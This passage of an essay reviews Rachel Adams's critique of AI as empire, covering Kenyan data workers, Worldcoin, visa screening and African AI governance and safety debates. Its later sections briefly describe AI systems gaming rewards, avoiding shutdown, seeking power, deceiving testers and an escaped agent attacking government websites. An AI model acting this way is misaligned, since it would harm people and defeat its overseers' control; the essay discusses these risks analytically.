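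The main rulings have favoured the moderators, but all of them were preliminary. The labour court said in February 2023 that Meta could stand trial in Kenya. In June 2023, in the group's case, it provisionally found that Meta was the moderators' primary employer. The Court of Appeal confirmed in September 2024 that both cases could go ahead against Meta. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its next ruling, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre still lists Motaung's case as ongoing. No court has decided whether his allegations are true, more than four years after he sued.

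Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, report that Sama asked Kenya's president for help with its legal problem. They also found at least 12 publicly documented engagements between the Kenyan state and global technology companies since 2023, many with little public information about the terms. In Adams's definition of empire, states and companies work together. In this case the company's partner is the workers' own government, which wants the jobs, rather than the US government.

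### Conditions at Sama since 2023

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 and now mainly labels data for AI. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that rates employers, gave the company's working conditions in Kenya and Uganda 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Workers now earn more than the legal minimum wage and are paid on time. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary by just over 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, or about $1.40 an hour for a 40-hour week.

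Sama says it bases its pay on a recognised method for calculating a living wage. Fairwork found that the company left dependants out when it calculated food costs, usually a poor household's largest expense. Sama's minimum pay remains below independent living wage estimates that include dependants. Some workers told Fairwork that they had to borrow money to get by.

Job insecurity is probably a bigger problem than the hourly rate. As of October 2025, Sama had given no worker a permanent contract, even after years of service. When a project ends, Sama can put workers "on the bench", where they wait without wages or benefits for a new contract that may not come. Workers said fear of this made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. The company now has a written policy that protects union membership, but it has not recognised an independent union.

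Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers and did not aim for a representative sample. Sama refused access to the sites and permission for a company-wide survey, so the researchers had to recruit through unions, other contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with complaints. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked proof of compliance. Still, Fairwork credits Sama with 22 changes or commitments, including pay for compulsory meetings, which makes its criticisms more believable.

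Six months after Fairwork's final score, Sama's layoffs showed the danger of relying on one customer. In April 2026, the company announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That was about a third of the Kenyan workforce Fairwork had counted. Sama had tried unsuccessfully to keep the work. The older cases are also still disputed. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported in November that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

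### Automation and offshored jobs

Adams also claims that AI will take this kind of work away. In her *Foreign Policy* article, she describes a race to the bottom in which machines become cheaper than people, and work that rich countries once sent abroad returns to them. If an American bank replaced a call centre in Nairobi with a chatbot, for example, no American would get the jobs, but the money that once paid Kenyan wages would go to an AI company in California.

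This is plausible, and it would come at a bad time for Kenya. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services, and according to Fairwork the government is prioritizing outsourcing firms like Sama.

Her evidence is weaker than her claim. She cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI puts up to 5% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean at risk of full automation, with women the most affected. The full range is 2% to 5%, and it covers jobs of every kind, so it does not measure how much offshored work will return to rich countries. The same study, which the Bank wrote with the International Labour Organization, found that AI could make workers more productive in 8% to 14% of jobs, but that poor digital infrastructure would stop many of them from benefiting. This finding supports her argument about exclusion better than her argument about lost jobs.

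Adams also expects the least educated to suffer most. But generative AI is best at office tasks such as answering customers and processing forms, and in poorer countries the people who do these tasks tend to have more schooling than average. Farmers and market traders have less to fear from it. Her remark in the same article that AI threatens the rising middle class fits this pattern better.

Two months later she was more cautious. She told France 24 that "we don't have a precise understanding" of what AI will do to African labour markets, largely because most Africans work in the informal economy and developers design AI for formal businesses. This is hard to reconcile with her December forecast that AI would push "many millions" into insecure work. The February statement is more reliable, since no African study she cites measures the effect.

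### Iris scans and visa screening

Adams extends her argument about data to people's bodies. The fifth chapter includes a section called "Biometric Empires", and at the start of the first chapter she says she will examine how AI at borders denies some people entry and works as a "technology of race". Two well-known cases from outside the book's published excerpt can help test these claims.

Worldcoin is a project of Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It offers people a way to prove online that they are human. The Orb, a metal sphere about the size of a beach ball, photographs a person's irises and converts their pattern into a code, which is 12,800 digits long according to Annett, Keagle and Giordano's *The Orb's Eye*. The system compares the code with earlier ones to make sure that nobody registers twice, then issues a digital identity and some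 of the project's cryptocurrency. Before the official launch in July 2023, the company scanned half a million irises in what it called a field test, which led to many accounts of exploitation and deception, according to TechCentral.

In Kenya the reward was worth about $50, and some 350,000 people signed up before the government suspended the scheme in August 2023. In May 2025 the High Court ruled the collection unlawful. The company had not carried out the privacy risk assessment that Kenyan law requires, and the judge held that consent obtained by paying people in cryptocurrency was not valid. The court ordered the company to delete the Kenyan data within seven days, supervised by the data protection commissioner.

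The Worldcoin case supports Adams on one important point, because the same offer puts far more pressure on a poor person to agree. Fifty dollars is a small reward in San Francisco but a week's income or more for many Kenyans. However, the company also scanned people in Europe, and Spain's regulator stopped it from doing so in Spain in March 2024. Kenya's institutions used their own law against a wealthy foreign company and won, which subjects of an empire could seldom do. Worldcoin uses the scans to verify identity, so they are at most a distant input to AI models like ChatGPT.

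Border screening fits her argument about race more closely. From 2015, Britain's Home Office used software to rate visa applicants green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Applicants from countries on a secret list were more likely to be rated red, which brought closer scrutiny and more refusals. Campaigners argued that those refusals then counted as evidence that the nationality was risky, so earlier red ratings helped justify later ones. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool in court, and the Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before a judge ruled. The software was fairly simple and barely counts as AI. A modern system trained on past visa decisions could learn the same pattern without anyone writing a list, and it would be harder to challenge.

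### Better off, but by how much?

Defenders of the industry reply that people take these jobs because the alternatives are worse. Earthbound Report accepts that AI work has lifted some Kenyans out of poverty and given them a steady income, at least for now. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying much more than the local rate would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mining also gives Congo's government revenue it would not otherwise have. If the AI companies left, most of these people would be poorer, as the example of the 1,108 in Nairobi shows.

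Even if all of this is true, the terms may still be unfair. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer used the term "mutually advantageous exploitation" for deals in which both sides gain but the stronger side takes an unfairly large share. For example, a thirsty traveller who pays a thousand dollars for a bottle of water is better off than without it, but the seller has still taken advantage of the traveller's thirst.

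Janah's argument looks weak beside OpenAI's contract. Raising a worker's pay from $2 to $4 an hour would have raised the price by 16%, from $12.50 to $14.50, adding $32,000 to a budget of $200,000. It is hard to believe that this would have made ChatGPT fail. Higher pay at Sama might have drawn some teachers and nurses away from their jobs. That harm is a reason to set wages carefully, but not to keep them near the legal minimum.

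It is harder to say what a fair share would be. OpenAI's enormous value does not settle the question, because thousands of other people could have labelled the same text, and workers who are easy to replace earn little even when the product depends on their work. Garment workers and coffee growers face the same difficulty. Adams needs a standard independent of the market price. A living wage that covers a worker's children is a modest one, and according to Fairwork, Sama's lowest salaries still fall short of it.

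Adams told France 24 that click work would not be a route out of poverty because it is unstable as well as badly paid. The evidence from Nairobi supports her point about instability. Meta could end its contract, while the people who did the work had no permanent jobs and no recognised union to bargain for them.

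## What the book implies for AI governance and safety

Adams wants to change who makes AI and who decides how the world uses it. That is a larger change than giving data workers in Nairobi permanent contracts, though such contracts would make them more secure. The book's last chapter, "The Way Out", covers the limits and "new horizons" of AI ethics, what governments should do, and "a different kind of leader". Adams has also proposed remedies, some much milder than the book's, in interviews, policy papers and a strategy she helped write for the African Union.

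### Support for local developers

During the Paris summit in February 2025, Adams told France 24 that African governments should adopt policies that loosen large technology companies' hold on African markets and help local developers flourish. She said local developers understand their communities better and can work on hard local problems instead of enriching "tech billionaires". She wanted global rules on malicious use and misinformation, and worried that international debates often neglect African priorities. In her interview with UN Geneva, she urged the UN's new AI bodies to listen to indigenous perspectives and the general public.

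African governments can do some of this alone. Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over WhatsApp's treatment of Nigerian users and their data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. But Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and a company might leave a smaller market rather than pay that much. A fine also doesn't create local competitors, which need money, computers and customers. The state is often one of the biggest customers in a poor country, so governments may help local firms more by buying from them than by fining foreign companies.

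### What "decoupled" would require

The publisher's summary of Adams's book goes much further and calls for decoupling AI from wealthier nations. No country could do this today if the call is taken literally. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a single Dutch company supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. China has spent tens of billions of dollars trying to replace these suppliers and has only partly succeeded.

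A looser kind of decoupling is more realistic. A group of countries could buy foreign chips, install them in a shared data centre under their own laws and run open-weight models there. Foreign suppliers could still refuse to sell the next generation of chips, but they could not switch off the machines already in place. Rosén and Adams similarly propose that countries of the Global South share clusters of AI chips. Adams's African Observatory on Responsible AI, in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, asks for a global fund to pay for computing power in poorer countries. Rich countries would presumably provide most of the money, so the fund would decentralise AI without decoupling it.

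African countries also have ties to both the United States and China, the two powers in Adams's account. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes the expansion of American and Chinese firms in Africa as "something of a digital land grab". Dependence on either country can be risky. The paper discusses a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters through cameras supplied by Huawei, an accusation China denied. But governments would want to keep some of these ties. According to the Social Science Research Council (SSRC, 2026), South Africa's surveillance systems use Huawei's facial recognition, while Ethiopia's leading private AI ventures grew out of work with diaspora researchers in the United States and Europe.

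Adams's example of a powerful African initiative, the Artificial Intelligence for Development programme (AI4D), depends on foreign money. She praised it to France 24, saying she believed it was the largest fund of its kind in Africa. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office finance it. They also support a safety research hub that her centre and the University of Cape Town opened in November 2025, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025).

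This does not make her a hypocrite, because a grant moves money to Africa rather than extracting it, and African researchers need capital from somewhere. But relying on grants leaves them exposed to decisions made in Ottawa and London. About two weeks after the Paris summit, Britain announced it would cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. African governments could reduce that risk by paying a share themselves.

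### The African Union's strategy

In July 2024, four months before Adams's book came out, the African Union adopted the Continental AI Strategy, which she had helped to draft. Rosén and Adams summarise its five pillars as harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation.

The strategy's list of risks overlaps heavily with the book's concerns. The African Observatory on Responsible AI describes four categories:

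- environmental risks, including data centres' use of power and water, and the dumping of old AI hardware in Africa
- system-level risks, such as damage to democracy and greater inequality
- structural risks, from cyberattacks and biased systems to job losses
- risks to African values, for example when models that contain little African language or culture displace indigenous knowledge.

Adams's book argues that a better world depends on halting AI's current course, while the strategy presents AI as a way to speed up development. Writing in Africa Is a Country, Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke place the strategy within a story they call "African renaissance 2.0", in which the continent skips traditional industrialisation and becomes prosperous through technology. They object that this story plays down debt, dependence on foreign infrastructure and unequal ownership, which are inequalities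 that Adams's book emphasises.

That does not mean she changed her mind between the two. The drafters needed a text that 55 member states could accept, and few presidents would endorse a plan to wait for a fairer AI industry. The Union also cannot halt development in California or Hangzhou, so it can only help its members deal with the results.

The strategy is not binding. Rosén and Adams defend this as a deliberate choice that kept less prepared countries from being left out. In its submission, the Observatory is more critical of African frameworks in general, saying that they lack enforceable mandates and that initiatives start from nothing, run out of funds and collapse. Still, a voluntary text can be useful in diplomacy. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) treats the strategy as a way for African governments to coordinate their positions before international negotiations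 reach their final stages.

### Constraint as capability

The paper Adams wrote with SAS, an American company that sells analytics and AI software, is even more hopeful. Rosén and Adams argue that countries adopting AI late can write rules from scratch, power new data centres with renewable energy and choose small models that suit local needs. One of their examples is InkubaLM, a model for African languages built by the Johannesburg company Lelapa AI. They also want governments to set rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, before they become common. Governments would register the most autonomous agents, evaluate their capabilities, decide when a person must be able to override them and require incident reports.

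In SAS's *New report reveals how emerging markets could hold 'structural advantage'*, Adams said this was "not a story about assistance or catching up". She thinks leadership in AI will also depend on how coherent and trustworthy a country's systems are.

Rosén and Adams retain some of the book's worries. They fear that AI could limit what poorer countries can decide for themselves, as foreign rule once did. They also concede that earlier digital leapfrogging left some communities dependent on technology they had no power to design or govern. But they rely heavily on partnerships with companies and count SAS's free courses among the helpful programmes. SAS edited the text, which differs from an earlier version published by Adams's centre, so individual phrases may not be hers.

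There is little evidence yet that late adopters govern AI better. Old laws can get in the way of new ones, but countries that have regulated technology for decades also have the inspectors, auditors and judges to enforce a new law. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Many governments have the clean slate that Rosén and Adams describe but have written very few rules for AI.

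### Warnings of catastrophe and the US–China rivalry

EthicsLab reported that Adams links warnings that AI threatens humankind to the US–China rivalry. One possible explanation is that if a technology could end humanity, it seems safer for only a few responsible actors to control it. Those who give the warning can then present their own control as a safety measure, and countries without frontier models must accept rules they did not write.

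Even if this describes the motives correctly, it does not show the warnings are false. The nuclear powers had a selfish interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep their weapons while barring other signatories from acquiring them, but the spread of nuclear weapons was still dangerous. To dismiss existential risk from AI, Adams would need to show that developers can control very capable systems, or that such systems will not exist.

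The rivalry has also worked against the warnings, since fear of China has probably sped up American AI more than it has slowed it. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, it cited weapons and human rights abuses rather than the risk of extinction.

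Adams's argument is stronger if it concerns which risks get attention and money. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving its testers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when institutions use it, for example when a credit-scoring system denies informal workers loans and gives them no way to appeal. Government safety institutes, nearly all of them in rich countries, mainly study model risks. A model that passes all their tests can still fail in a language that nobody tested.

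Orembo nevertheless calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate, and Adams has moved toward this view too. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, her paper with Segun and colleagues, includes existential risks in its definition of AI safety and describes the dangers of frontier models as universal, though unequal in their effects. But its examples of militarisation and "loss of control" mostly involve people misusing AI: armed groups that seize military equipment, private military contractors and terrorist propaganda. It says much less about systems that pursue their own goals.

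### Reasons of the Global South's own

Cecil Abungu, a Cambridge researcher and one of Adams's co-authors on that paper, had already made a fuller case. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI a month after Adams's book, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) consider systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They discuss six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, mass manipulation, the further subordination of local cultures, and mass death.

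The first five depend on weaknesses that many of these countries already have. Foreign powers have been accused of supplying drones to both sides in Sudan, and could also supply AI weapons, so an army or militia would not need to develop its own. Dictators sometimes fall because soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing those soldiers with obedient machines would remove that check.

The sixth danger comes from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a system by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they cannot specify all of it, so the system may learn to earn its reward some other way, as game-playing programs have done by exploiting glitches. Human graders also sometimes reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources and power,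 because these help with almost any goal. In the worst case, humanity would not survive. Abungu and colleagues consider such deaths especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it.

None of this depends on what the US or Chinese government wants. However, misalignment is less specific to the Global South than the other dangers, since a system beyond human control would threaten Norway as well as Niger. A finance minister in Niger might reasonably ask why a country with so many urgent needs should assign its few experts to the problem.

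Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, take seriously the objection that safety is a luxury for countries that have already met basic needs. They answer that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already present in Africa, that dependence on foreign technology is growing, and that large technology firms help decide which problems governments regard as urgent. Their reply is convincing for present harms, but for misalignment the better answer is that governments could share the cost, because one team of experts could advise many of them.

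Abungu and colleagues doubt that national laws would be enough. People can get around a blocked website with a virtual private network, and the data centre that runs the model may be in another country. They therefore recommend coalitions that put pressure on AI companies and Western governments while developers are still building these systems. Abungu and colleagues are too pessimistic about national regulators, though. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI, but in July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. Meta resumed only after agreeing to changes.

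### How harm reaches countries that do not build the models

An AI agent in a foreign data centre can attack a ministry's website in Lusaka as easily as one in London, and the defences in Lusaka may be weaker. Segun and colleagues warn in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that AI programming tools can find and exploit flaws in poorly protected government sites. A criminal could direct such an attack, or an agent that had escaped its developer's control could exploit the same flaws. The affected government would have no power over the company that trained the agent and might have no access to records of what the agent did.

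Less dramatic failures already cross borders. In July 2026, according to Orembo, the UN's new scientific panel on AI presented a preliminary report that included cases of machine translation turning "antibiotics" into "insecticides". This was a malfunction rather than a loss of control, but it could kill a patient who followed the instructions. In both situations, people far from the developer suffer from behaviour that its tests missed.

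AI dangers can also start in poorer countries. Darlington Akogo, who runs the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI, prompted an AI agent without safety guardrails to design toxic substances and concluded that language models have significant potential for misuse. He described the experiment at a September 2025 webinar with Adams, which Research ICT Africa reported in *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). He gave this warning as an African developer with no obvious stake in the contest between the United States and China.

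### Differences among governments

African governments have differing views of these risks. Iluobe and Selvan rated 13 national strategies, the African Union's strategy, and 35 speeches and official statements. Every national strategy heavily emphasized development, but attention to safety varied widely.

| Country | Safety in the national strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
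| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |

The ratings reflect two researchers' reading of the documents and measure what governments say, not what they do. Ethiopia's strategy differs widely from the message of its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, who has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Even the more cautious governments mostly discuss disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to concentrated power or to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems.

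In Africa Is a Country, Nyamnjoh and Timcke help to explain this variety by describing four accounts besides the renaissance story. One stresses Africans' vulnerability to harm, one is an anti-colonial account of extraction, one is about national sovereignty, and one draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy of mutual dependence. Adams's book belongs mainly to the anti-colonial account, which they say explains who owns AI and who does the work, but can make Africans look powerless and hide differences between them. The sovereignty account can overstate African governments' power, because a government can declare authority over AI while still renting foreign computers. It also tends to assume that a stronger state will use its power for its people, which is a poor assumption for a Ugandan activist whose own police use facial recognition.

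These differences showed at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers framed the safety session around making national rules compatible. Scientists warned that frontier models had shown an ability to deceive people, but most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity, according to Orembo. Pakistan's delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that fit developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister observed that when a few places have the infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

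All three objected to the present distribution of power, but they asked for different things. The remedy for Pakistan's complaint is a share in writing the rules, while the remedy for Costa Rica's is laboratories that can test models independently. A country could join the negotiations and still have to rely on American or British evidence.

The submission from Adams's African Observatory on Responsible AI contains a similar tension. The Observatory asks the Dialogue to avoid detailed rules so that African countries can design their own, but it also wants the UN to set enforceable minimum standards and create a global system of redress for people harmed by AI from abroad. These aims are compatible if the minimum standards cover only a few serious harms. Agreeing on those harms will be difficult, since Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire would probably list different ones.

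Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because 54 separate ones would be unrealistic. Segun and colleagues also want an African institute, with tests in more than 25 African languages. Such an institute could check whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice in Hausa. With enough skilled staff and access to the model, it could also check whether the chatbot deceives its testers.
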